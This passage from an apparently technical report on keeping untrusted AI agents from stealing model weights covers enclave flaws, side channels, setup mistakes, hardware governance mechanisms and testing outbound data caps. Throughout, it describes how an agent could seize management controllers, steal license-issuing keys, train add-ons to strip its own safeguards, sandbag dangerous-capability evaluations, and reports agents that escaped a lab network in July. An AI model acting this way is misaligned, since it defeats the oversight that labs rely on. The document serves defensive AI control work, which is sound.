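Unlike the interposer attacks, Fabricked defeats a protection that AMD promised. AMD's threat model treats the motherboard's firmware as untrusted because cloud companies control it, so the enclave should have been safe even from malicious firmware. The flaw also makes securing the management network more important, because an agent that took over a server's management controller might gain the access the attack requires.

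Another flaw affected integrity, the guarantee that nobody can alter a program while it runs. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* reports that the host's hypervisor could change a hidden processor setting and potentially corrupt a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, which a lab should assume a capable agent might obtain. AMD has released fixes.

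After a firmware fix, the key store has to reject machines still running the old version, just as it has to reject old versions of an enclave program. For Level 5, RAND recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this search should include the enclave's own components.

A lab could use its own agents for this search, as OpenAI did for its training network in October. Enclaves contain much less software than a research network, but it would be optimistic to assume a similar search would find nothing.

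### What timing and memory patterns reveal

A program can leak a secret without anyone reading its memory. Suppose a program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with three correct characters takes slightly longer to reject than a guess with none, so the response time reveals how much of the guess is right. Similarly, if a program looks up each letter of a message in a table in memory, an observer who learns which row it reads also learns the letter, even if the table is encrypted.

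An enclave hides its memory contents from the host, but the host shares hardware with the enclave and can observe some of its activity. Security researchers call these leaks side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that lets a host trace which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses on an Intel processor. AMD's *SNPeek* describes a similar toolkit for AMD processors that uses machine learning to estimate how much information leaks. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* covers leaks through the settings that divide cache and memory bandwidth among programs.

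AMD considers all of these techniques outside its threat model. It advises programmers to write constant-time code, which takes the same time to run whatever the secret is. This can protect a short cryptographic routine, but it doesn't stop someone with a device on the memory connection. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from constant-time code inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest generation, Zen 5, can also hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but a device on the memory connection bypasses that software.

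Language models have received less study. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains that a model generates text through a predictable series of memory accesses, which another program on the same machine might observe. It reports that nobody has systematically examined what these accesses reveal about models in enclaves. Accelerators may also leak information to one another. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns one such route, between GPUs that share a host's memory.

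Besides disabling the performance counters, NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts the accelerator's precise timers by design, as Asad and Grunseid found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This restriction made some of their timing measurements negative.

Side channels are usually slow, so they threaten keys much more than weights. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four minutes, while 3 terabytes of weights would take more than 700,000 years. But an agent that has copied the encrypted weights needs only the key to read them. A lab should therefore keep other work off the machines that handle keys, since a program on a separate machine has far less shared hardware to observe.

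### Approved steps that leak in combination

Approved operations can each be safe alone and still reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a company lets anyone ask for the average salary of a group but never for one person's. Someone who learns that ten people earn $50,000 on average, and that nine of them earn $49,000 on average, can work out that the tenth earns $59,000.

A hostile host that combines an accelerator's signed operations in a similar way breaks the guarantee that approved code keeps the weights secret. Thiergart and colleagues write that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism against this.

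The risk depends on where the software that controls the accelerator runs. In NVIDIA's design, it runs in the confidential virtual machine, so an agent on the host would first have to break into that machine. In a design that leaves the processor out of the enclave, the host sends commands directly, and the accelerator has to check their sequence itself. The problem is therefore more urgent when the processor is not trusted.

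### Mistakes in the setup

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate flaws in the products from risks that a lab introduces by using them badly. Several of the mistakes they describe would let an agent reach the weights without finding any flaw in a chip:

- The lab leaves an enclave in debug mode, which allows the host to observe the program inside. If the key store releases the key to an enclave in this mode, it would probably release it outside an enclave too.
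- The key store doesn't check attestation reports properly, so a malicious program can pass as the approved one.
- A rule in the key store allows requests from somewhere other than the enclave, perhaps left over from a test.
- The program in the enclave accepts a connection without verifying who is at the other end. Its traffic passes through the host, so an agent there could pose as the key store.

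These mistakes are easy to make because the model still answers normally. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) provides a harmless example. The researchers measured performance in a confidential virtual machine with Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, switched off. They disclosed this and made no claims about security. The benchmark still ran without trouble, so a lab that judged its setup only by whether the model worked might not notice a missing protection.

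For an untrusted agent, misconfiguration is probably a bigger danger than any published hardware attack. The agent may help write the configuration, and it can test for mistakes at any hour. An open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests went unnoticed for months, and a wrong setting in a key store would be even harder to notice.

### What confidential computing costs in speed

If enclaves slowed models a lot, labs would have a strong reason to leave them off. Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third of a model's speed.

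Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, tested two models on a single H100 with and without confidential computing. With it on, total output fell 15% for Mistral-7B, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 994 to 820. They report larger drops, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed. The first word of an answer also took 22% to 28% longer to appear.

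Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured the newer B200 with much larger models. They ran each test on the same server with confidential mode on and off.

| Hardware | Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Answering, with standard software | 35% to 39% |
| One B200 | Answering, with patched software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | Answering, 229-billion-parameter MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% |
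| Eight B200s | Answering, the same model | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | Training models of 41 to 43 billion parameters | 10% to 13% |

The large gap between standard and patched software comes from how the processor sends commands to the accelerator. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it travels through an encrypted channel. In one test, computing a single step of a model's answer took 181 separate commands, and confidential mode made the step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the commands in advance and sent them together, confidential mode made the step only 4% longer.

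In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises near-native performance with no code changes. Existing code may well run unchanged, but these results suggest that a lab has to adapt its software to keep the overhead low. The low overhead that Asad and Grunseid found for answering with suitable software is consistent with NVIDIA's own tests on Blackwell, where overhead was minimal.

Confidential computing will probably slow research more than it slows answering questions. The 10% to 13% slowdown in training comes entirely from encrypting the data that accelerators exchange, so better software can't easily remove it. On a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, that would be like losing more than 10,000 of them. The slowdown could be greater for a frontier model, because the test used a single server. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle.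 Agents' experiments also use new code constantly, and much of it would probably send commands to the accelerators one by one, which is slower.

A lab doesn't have to accept this overhead everywhere. Small experiments that never use valuable weights can run on ordinary machines, while inference on the lab's best model runs inside an enclave with an overhead of a few percent.

### Why enclaves are still worth using

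An agent can't open a server or install a device in a memory slot, so the 2025 hardware attacks matter mainly if a person helps, knowingly or not. A technician might install a tampered memory module that arrived as a spare part, and a second person in the room might see nothing wrong. This is harder to arrange than a software attack, and a lab can make it harder still by doing inspections and controlling spare parts.

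Labs are also less exposed to TEE.fail than the services it damaged most. Many of those services use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the machine's owner, but the owner can open the machine whenever they like. Intel and AMD designed their server products for datacenters where the operator provides the physical security. A lab with its own guarded building meets that assumption, as long as it doesn't expect the enclave to protect the weights from its own staff.

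Enclaves and guards also compensate for each other's weaknesses. Guards can keep out someone with an interposer, but they can't see an agent taking over an operating system. An enclave means that agent has to find another flaw or a setup mistake before it can read the weights, and its attempts give monitors more chances to detect it.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need Level 4 or 5. But RAND also requires the enclave to include protection against physical attacks, which current processors lack. A lab would have to add it, for example with a tamper-resistant housing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes this kind of housing for accelerators.

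For a finished model, a slowdown of a few percent seems worth accepting for an extra barrier between a compromised host and the weights. The case is weaker for training, where the slowdown is larger and the programs change too often to review each one closely. In either case, a lab would be unwise to raise its cap on outbound data because the weights are in an enclave. The cap would still slow a theft if someone broke into the enclave, and it doesn't depend on the enclave's chips.

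## Chips that enforce or prove rules about their own use

A hardware-enabled governance mechanism is a feature in or on a chip that enforces or proves a rule about how the chip is used, such as how long it may run, which other chips it may exchange data with, or how large a model it may train. A secure enclave, by contrast, hides a program's data but doesn't limit what an approved program does with the chip.

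Most of these proposals are meant for governments. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that chips are a good place to apply rules because, unlike data and algorithms, they can't be copied and sent around the world, and because a few companies design and make nearly all advanced chips. A regulator could use these mechanisms to check a company, or two rival countries could use them to check each other.

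These designs guard against the chip's owner, who can open the machine, replace parts and spend years looking for a weakness. Much of the engineering therefore goes into seals and keys that the owner never gets. An untrusted AI agent may control all the software around the chip, but it can't open the case. A lab that borrows these ideas can skip some of the hardest engineering, as long as it keeps the keys where its agents can't reach them.

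| Mechanism | What it measures | What it can block | Who holds the keys | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring license | Time or amount of use since the last license | All further work, or only work above a set size | The issuer, which could be a regulator, the chipmaker or the lab | Proposed |
| Fixed set | Which chips are at the other end of each link | Fast communication with chips outside the set | Whoever can change the list of members | Proposed |
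| Interconnect limit | Data per second between groups of chips | Most large training runs | No key needed, but someone controls the limiter's settings | Small prototypes |
| Location check | How quickly a chip answers a known server | Nothing by itself | Each chip has its own identity key | In use on over 100,000 GPUs |
| flexHEG | What enters and leaves the accelerator | Whatever the current rules forbid | The parties that must approve a rule change | A design, with prototypes of some parts |

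### Licenses that expire

O'Gara and colleagues describe accelerators that work only while they have a valid license. In a typical design, the license is a short message, signed by the issuer, that names one chip and allows it a certain amount of use. The chip has the issuer's public key built in, so it can check the signature without contacting the issuer. It keeps a count of its use in memory that the host can't reset, and when the allowance runs out, it stops working until someone supplies a new license.

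*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests a narrower license, required only for computations with certain properties, such as training runs above a set size. Small jobs would continue without one.

Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might add licensing to accelerators labs already own. The companies that design the chips or their components would have to help, because the hardware accepts only firmware they have signed. On some chips, someone with physical access can defeat the signature check. This is a serious weakness if the licensing is meant to constrain the chips' owner, but a much smaller one if it is meant to constrain an agent.

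Licensing is probably the most useful of these mechanisms for a lab that needs to stop an agent. If the lab stopped issuing new licenses, every accelerator would stop, including any that staff had forgotten or that an agent had hidden in the scheduler's records. The lab wouldn't have to find every copy of the model first, which took OpenAI ten days in July.

The lab has to choose how long a license lasts. With daily licenses, an accelerator could run for up to 24 hours after the decision to stop, which is much slower than cutting the power. Hourly licenses would shorten this delay, but then a one-hour failure of the issuing system could halt every training run in the building. At a few hundred bytes per license, a day's supply for 100,000 accelerators would fill tens of megabytes, so a person could carry it in on a disc from a machine with no network connection.

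Carrying the licenses by hand would be worth the trouble, because an agent that took over a cluster server holding the issuing key could renew its own licenses indefinitely and refuse to renew everyone else's. OpenAI's agents recovered a signing key for the internal package service in July, so a lab should expect its own agents to look for the license-issuing key.

A license also can't stop one program on a chip without stopping the others. Letting the licenses lapse would stop the lab's most important experiment along with an agent's unapproved copy, which gives staff a reason to hesitate.

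### Chips that communicate only within a fixed set

Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators with very fast links between them. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips that are tightly connected to each other but hard to connect to chips outside the group. Someone who bought or stole many fixed sets would have plenty of computing power but couldn't easily combine it to train one large model.

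O'Gara and colleagues suggest enforcing this kind of rule by encrypting the links between components. Before two chips exchange data, each proves its identity and they agree on a secret key. A chip that isn't on the list of members gets no key, so it can't read what the others send. The same feature could prove to an outsider how many chips took part in a training run.

Chipmakers might want this for commercial reasons too. NVIDIA sells cheaper graphics cards for gaming, and some customers have connected large numbers of them to train AI, in breach of its terms of service. A limit on how many cards can be linked would help NVIDIA keep its gaming and AI markets separate.

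The fixed set is the closest of these proposals to the Level 5 draft, which already requires accelerators that share a model in a weight enclave to authenticate one another before they exchange data. A lab would only have to add a rule about which partners each accelerator accepts. The accelerators in the enclave would then reject links from accelerators that run agents' experiments, even if an agent controlled every host and switch in between. An agent that had taken over the scheduler also couldn't combine thousands of idle accelerators into one large training run.

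An agent could still use each set separately. If a set is big enough to run the model, the agent could start an extra copy there, and with a hundred sets it could run a hundred copies. The rule therefore protects well against unapproved training but poorly against unapproved copies.

Fixed sets are also a problem in a research cluster, because accelerators fail often and every replacement has to join a set. Repairs take longer if technicians approve each replacement by hand with a key kept off the network, but if a program approves them automatically, an agent can try to take over that program. A lab could reasonably use fixed sets for the machines that serve a finished model, where the grouping seldom changes, and leave its experimental machines more flexible.

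### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

Slowing the links between groups of accelerators can achieve much of what locking them would. A limit on traffic between groups could allow a cluster to run models but not train them, because training requires the groups to exchange gradients after every step, whereas copies of a finished model can answer questions without exchanging anything.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this idea for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* calculates how much more traffic training needs than generating text. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so its gradients take up about 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each. A group of accelerators needs about 270 gigabytes per second to send and receive that much every ten seconds. A group of 72 accelerators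 that each write 10,000 tokens per second produces only about 1.4 megabytes of text per second. Training therefore needs well over 100,000 times as much traffic as generating text.

They then measured traffic between two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 accelerators. Training averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. They worried that image and video generation might look like training, but images peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, and short videos needed less because each takes so long to compute. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would have allowed the text, image and video traffic and blocked ordinary training. At that speed, a single exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take more than two weeks.

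The obvious way around the limit is to communicate less. An existing method called DiLoCo does this by letting each group train separately for many steps before combining results. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic in the experiment fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still appeared as bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitoring software easily detected.

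An alarm for bursts is different from a hard limit, though, because a patient user could spread an exchange out. Sending 100 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second takes about 28 hours. A rough calculation from the measured rates puts the ordinary training run at about an hour and a half, so the limit would make the low-communication version perhaps 20 times slower but wouldn't prevent it. The limit protects larger models much better. With a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 and ten-second steps, the accelerators would work for 83 minutes and then wait more than two weeks for the next exchange.

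The test leaves several problems open, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe most of them frankly:

- Their monitor is software on the servers it watches, so whoever controls the servers can falsify the readings. They call the mechanism "trivially spoofable in this implementation".
- The monitor takes a reading every 15 seconds and covered only the links that the tests used. A complete version would have to include the management network and every other network card.
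- Loading a model onto the accelerators exceeds the limit, so there has to be an exception. One option is a trusted server that checks the weights before sending them in.
- Reinforcement learning consists mostly of the model writing answers, with comparatively little traditional training, so it may fit under the limit. Training a small add-on instead of the whole model may fit too.
- Four accelerators are very few. Nobody knows yet whether the normal traffic in a frontier lab's clusters is as low as in the experiment.

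The problem with add-ons seems the most serious for a lab worried about its agents. An agent that wanted to change its own behavior, or remove a safeguard from a copy of itself, could use an add-on instead of training a new model from scratch. A compact add-on of 200 megabytes would cross the limited link in less than four minutes. It could also be small enough to train within one group of accelerators, where the limit doesn't apply.

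Within those bounds, the mechanism works well inside a lab because the lab owns the cables. Having a separate device enforce the limit eliminates the false readings. In 2026, the engineering company Amodo built a prototype that uses smart network cards to limit the traffic of each tray of accelerators in a rack. An agent on the host can't reconfigure the cards if they take their settings only from the management network. On a cluster that only serves models, the limit would also slow theft from one group of machines to the next, since moving 3 terabytes of weights between them would take about five weeks. The exception for loading models would be the weak point, so a person should probably have to enable it.

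A research cluster can't use such a limit, because training is what the lab built it for.

### Location checks

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its identity key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be at most

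d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometers. The owner can delay a reply and make the chip look farther away than it is, but can't make it look closer unless someone has copied its key. In practice, data takes indirect routes and waits in network equipment, so the estimate is rougher than the formula suggests. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best.

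Location verification is the only mechanism on the list already in wide use, because the United States wants to know whether advanced chips end up in China. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds, a newer kind of cloud provider, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool if they are outside the United States. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and it covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and communication delays. NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would start.

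Location checks do almost nothing to constrain an agent. An agent can't move an accelerator, and a check that is accurate to 20 miles can't distinguish a weight enclave from the office next door. A lab might use the underlying identity check to keep its inventory of accelerators up to date. It needs an up-to-date inventory if its key store releases keys only to chips the lab owns.

### The Chip Security Act

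The Chip Security Act, which would make chip tracking a legal requirement, is close to passing. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) calls his support a significant endorsement. As of December 5, the act is not law, and both chambers still have to vote.

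The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, including periodic audits of the place where the chips are supposed to be. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so it could carry out the law without any change to a chip.

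Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman also thinks a one-year deadline is much too long given the pace of AI. The criticism of inspections seems right, although the department could fix the problem by choosing random dates.

The act wouldn't limit what an exported chip computes, and it wouldn't cover chips in an American lab's own datacenter in the United States. It matters for constraining agents only indirectly. If every exported accelerator needs a reliable identity that software can't forge, chipmakers have a reason to build better roots of trust, and labs everywhere would get them too. That benefit would be lost if the department accepts audits instead.

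In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's own staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, but its announcement two weeks later makes his account easy to believe.

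### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Each mechanism described so far enforces one rule, and a rule that makes sense today may be useless in three years. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal would put a small general-purpose computer beside each accelerator to enforce whatever rules the responsible parties agree on. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it in a series of reports for ARIA, a British government research agency.

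The accelerator, its memory and the added computer are sealed together in a tamper-proof housing with sensors. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the device uses to sign its statements. The circuit can also be set to destroy the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses on the chip.

How strong the housing must be depends on its purpose. If the goal is to check what an owner has already done, tampering only needs to leave traces, because an inspector would notice if many devices had been opened. Guaranteeing future use requires housing that disables the accelerator when someone tampers with it, since an owner who had decided to break the agreement openly wouldn't care about traces.

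The added computer, called the guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and everything else. It can read the data and instructions that go into and out of the accelerator, and some of what happens inside it. Petrie and colleagues want the processor's design to be open source so that all parties can check it for backdoors.

If a rule limits how much computation may go into one model, each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own accelerator. The processors then identify themselves to one another, combine their counts over encrypted connections and sign a statement that the model took less than the permitted total. An outsider learns that the lab kept to the limit, but not the exact amount of computation or anything about the method. The processors could also be set to stop the run when it reaches the limit.

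**Checks on the interconnect.** For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne recommend a design they call the interlock, in which all data to and from the accelerator physically passes through the guarantee processor. This is much better than relying on the accelerator's reports about itself, because the rules hold even if its firmware is faulty or gives false reports. A promising way to build the interlock is to replace the network card, which already handles the accelerator's traffic, with one that also checks it. Other companies might be able to do this without the accelerator manufacturer's involvement.

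The guarantee processor can encrypt all data that leaves the device. Weights could then move only in a form that specific other flexHEG devices can decrypt, and those devices could block the model from running without its safeguards. Fixed sets of chips, location limits and expiring licenses would all be rules in the guarantee processor's software.

**Rule updates.** A device accepts a new rule only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it. Those parties could be the owner alone or a group of countries, a set number of which must agree. Different kinds of changes can need different approvers. Devices could also have to install an update regularly, for instance every three months, or the guarantee processor would block the accelerator. This gets security fixes to every device, but it also makes each update a temporary license to use the accelerator.

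An update can change who must approve later updates. This is useful if a treaty gains a new member, but an attacker who got one bad update approved could remove the approval requirement for all later ones. A lab that used flexHEG to constrain its own agents would be safer leaving this feature out, or requiring many more signatures for it than for an ordinary change.

### What flexHEG could do about an agent

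FlexHEG is designed to constrain the lab. Whether it also constrains an agent depends on who signs the rule updates. If the lab's automated build system could sign them, an agent that took over that system could rewrite the rules despite the sealed housing. If two members of the security team had to sign each update on machines with no network connection, the agent would have to deceive both of them.

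If the right people held the keys, the interlock would free NVIDIA's confidential mode from relying on the server's processor, because the guarantee processor would control the accelerator's traffic directly. An agent with full rights on the host then couldn't read the weights or send them anywhere the rules don't allow. The Level 5 draft calls for much the same protection in accelerators.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest a rule that requires a lab to evaluate a model regularly during training and stops the run if the model scores too high on dangerous abilities. They admit that a developer could train a model to score low deliberately. An untrusted model might also do this without being trained to, so a lab shouldn't expect the rule to catch the models the lab most needs to catch.

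The guarantee processor also cannot detect sabotage. It can count operations and check signatures, but a training run on subtly poisoned data uses the same number of operations as a clean one, and its traffic looks the same.

The lab could leave out the expensive tamper-resistant housing. An agent can't drill into a chip, so a locked room gives most of the same protection, unless the lab also wants to defend against its own staff or prove something to outsiders. The design would then be a small independent processor in the path of the data, with rules that only people can change. A smart network card with a firewall already does a simple version of this job, but it inspects only network traffic and can't check what the accelerator is computing.

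### How soon it could exist

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add the guarantee processor. Building it into the accelerator gives the best security and the best view of the data. They guess that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. Based on figures from the research group Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers began today, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034, but Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale use by 2027 to avoid missing the main wave of datacenter construction.

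Adding a separate device to existing accelerators would be faster. The device could plug into a free slot in the server or replace the network card or the management controller. Replacing the management controller seems a poor choice for constraining agents, since it is one of the first things an intruder in the cluster would attack. A separate device would also conflict with confidential computing, which currently stops other companies' devices from reading the accelerator's memory directly. A lab might have to choose between the two protections until NVIDIA changes this.

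Firmware needs no new parts, but only the companies that sign it can supply it, and outsiders can't easily check what it does on a proprietary chip. Software is the quickest option. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are both working on programs that run in secure enclaves on the server's processor and keep a credible record of how a model was trained. That record is a weak guarantee about the server's owner, who could use the physical attacks on enclaves published in 2025, but a better one about an AI agent that has no physical access to the server.

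A single lab can skip the second part of the estimate, the time for old chips to become useless, by putting its most sensitive models on the first new accelerators it receives. That wait matters for a treaty because a country could keep training on old chips in secret.

### Objections and replies

NVIDIA made the best-known objection in August 2025, after policymakers and commentators suggested that exported chips should have a remote off switch. The company said that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, and that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

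The company has a commercial interest in this position, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that Washington can switch off, but the argument is still good. An agent that stole the key to a kill switch could halt a lab's whole cluster, or threaten to. If a lab installs a kill switch to use against its agents, both the agents and hostile states would want to control it.

The flexHEG reports, which came out four months before the statement, address part of it. Petrie and colleagues made their design public, so it has no secret backdoor. The circuit that destroys the chip is separate from the guarantee processor, and nobody can trigger it remotely. But the device blocks its accelerator when no approved update arrives, so whoever approves updates can still shut it off remotely by withholding them, though this takes three months. Publishing the design makes this off switch easier to inspect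 but no less powerful. A lab that holds its own keys is in a better position than a foreign customer, because nobody outside the lab can shut off its chips. It still has to guard the keys and keep enough spare licenses or updates that losing a key doesn't stop all its work.

The guarantee processor is also a new place to attack. It sees everything the accelerator handles, so a flaw in it could expose the weights it should protect. The counterargument is that it can be small, simple and open to inspection, unlike an accelerator and its drivers. This is plausible for a device that enforces two or three fixed rules, but becomes less plausible as the rules grow more elaborate, and the ability to support elaborate rules is the proposal's main selling point.

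Secrecy is a large obstacle to using these chips between rivals, because a company won't accept a device that could reveal its methods to a competitor or a foreign government. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that badly designed mechanisms could help governments spy on their citizens. FlexHEG addresses these concerns by releasing only short signed statements. Secrecy is barely a problem inside a lab, because the lab is allowed to look at everything its agents do.

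Petrie and Aarne guess that labs would accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation required it and 20% if leaders strongly supported it. For a $10 billion datacenter, 1% to 2% is $100 million to $200 million. These figures are limits on what labs would tolerate, not estimates of what flexHEG would cost. False alarms could be more expensive than the parts, since one device that wrongly blocks its accelerator might interrupt a run on thousands of others.

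Much of the disagreement is about whether to build the hardware before knowing which rules it will enforce. O'Gara and colleagues think so, because chips take years to change and a government that waits for a crisis will have no tools. A lab that already runs agents on its clusters has a less speculative reason to want some of these features, but it can't buy them off the shelf. In the meantime, it can use existing network cards to limit traffic on its serving clusters, and ask its chipmaker for licensing firmware whose key only the lab holds.

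## Testing whether a site enforces what it claims

Most of what outsiders know about a lab's limits on its agents comes from the lab. Anthropic, for example, reports that it limits outgoing data but publishes neither the rate nor the mechanism. Someone who has to judge such a claim, such as a regulator or a board member, can ask five questions in order:

1. What exactly is the rule?
2. Which component enforces it?
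3. Who or what can change that component?
4. What happens if the component fails?
5. What evidence is there, and who produced it?

An early finding can be enough to reject a site's claim. If the component meant to enforce a rule is a setting on the same host where agents run code, the rule isn't enforceable, even if the site passes its tests.

### A claimed outbound cap

A lab's claim to limit how much data can leave an enclave is testable only if it includes a number. For an enclave holding a 3-terabyte model, the lab could claim that at most 8.2 gigabytes a day can leave over any cable, so that a full copy would take at least a year.

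The cap on outbound data has to apply at every moment. If a device on a 100-gigabit-per-second link only adds up the day's traffic at midnight, the whole model could leave in four minutes. The cap also has to cover every copy of the weights. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each checkpoint, the saved state of a training run, is also a portable copy of the model. The cap doesn't protect checkpoints stored outside the enclave.

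The lab might answer the second question by pointing to a rate setting in a network switch, though a transmitter built for one slow speed would be better. In either case the judge needs to see the wiring, because a cap limits only the cable it is on.

People and systems other than a switch's administrators can usually change it, including anyone who can reset the administrators' passwords, the supplier who signs the firmware, and any program that sends settings to switches automatically. If agents write the files that this program reads, they can change the switch too, even without a password. Changing the transmitter, by contrast, requires someone to replace it in person.

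If the device breaks, it can cut the link (failing closed) or let traffic pass without a limit (failing open). Some network equipment fails open on purpose, so that a fault doesn't cut off a business. Here, failing open could remove the limit for long enough for the model to be copied out. Failing closed is safer but stops all output from the enclave, and staff may then want a second link as a backup, which needs its own cap. Thiergart and colleagues face a similar problem with the encryption devices between sites, and they list backup arrangements for devices that fail closed among their open questions.

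The lab's own assurance is the weakest evidence. A printout of the switch's settings is a little better, but it comes from software that an agent might control. Measuring the traffic is much better. A tester with full administrator rights on a machine in the enclave could send meaningless data as fast as possible for an hour while a separate meter outside counts what arrives. If the cap works, the meter should count no more than about 340 megabytes, whereas an unrestricted 100-gigabit link could deliver 45 terabytes. The tester could then try to raise the limit with each account that an agent might plausibly obtain, and a technician could switch off the device that enforces the cap to see whether traffic stops or passes freely.

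### Published kinds of test

The hour-long measurement is a simple exfiltration test, an attempt to move data out of a protected system. Under a control in NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, organizations must prevent such transfers and test for them at a frequency they choose. Thiergart and colleagues include the control in the Level 5 draft but don't set a frequency, so a lab could meet the requirement with very infrequent tests. A sensible minimum would be a test after every network change, similar to Anthropic's practice of having testers check the sandbox before each evaluation.

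Other lists leave out this test. RAND's table of controls for model weights includes encryption, separate network segments and regular vulnerability scans, but no test in which someone tries to get data out. Vulnerability scans look for weaknesses in systems and their software, so they can miss a forgotten cable to the internet.

OpenAI is adding programs that regularly check whether its controls still work, along with tripwires, which are decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. Its models will also search for flaws across software, supporting services and configuration together, because testing each system separately can miss a route that runs through several of them, like the one the agents that escaped in July used. Frequent probing is especially useful in a research cluster, where a correct setting may become wrong within days.

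**Physical inspection.** The Level 5 draft includes regular inspections of critical hardware, using techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. NIST's version of the control also allows inspections at random or after a warning sign, such as changed packaging. These inspections are mostly meant to find parts that a spy has altered. For checking a limit on agents, comparing the cables with the wiring plan is probably more useful, and it takes no special equipment.

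After the July incident, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and worked with METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior. These outside reviews are useful, but they covered a past incident and don't certify that the rebuilt network is secure.

An audit also goes out of date. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits rely on snapshots, which suit AI systems badly because models and data change constantly. They recommend building testing and continuous monitoring into a datacenter from the start. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, suggests using attestation so that a lab could continuously prove to a regulator that it meets its security requirements, ideally without revealing weights or code. This could work well for rules that a chip enforces,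 but it wouldn't reveal an extra cable, since a chip can attest only to its own hardware and software.

Auditors add risk because they need access to systems that the lab is trying to protect. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a taskforce on these risks. Auditing physical limits carries less risk, because checking a cap requires the wiring plan, the device and a meter, but never the model weights.

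### What a passed test shows

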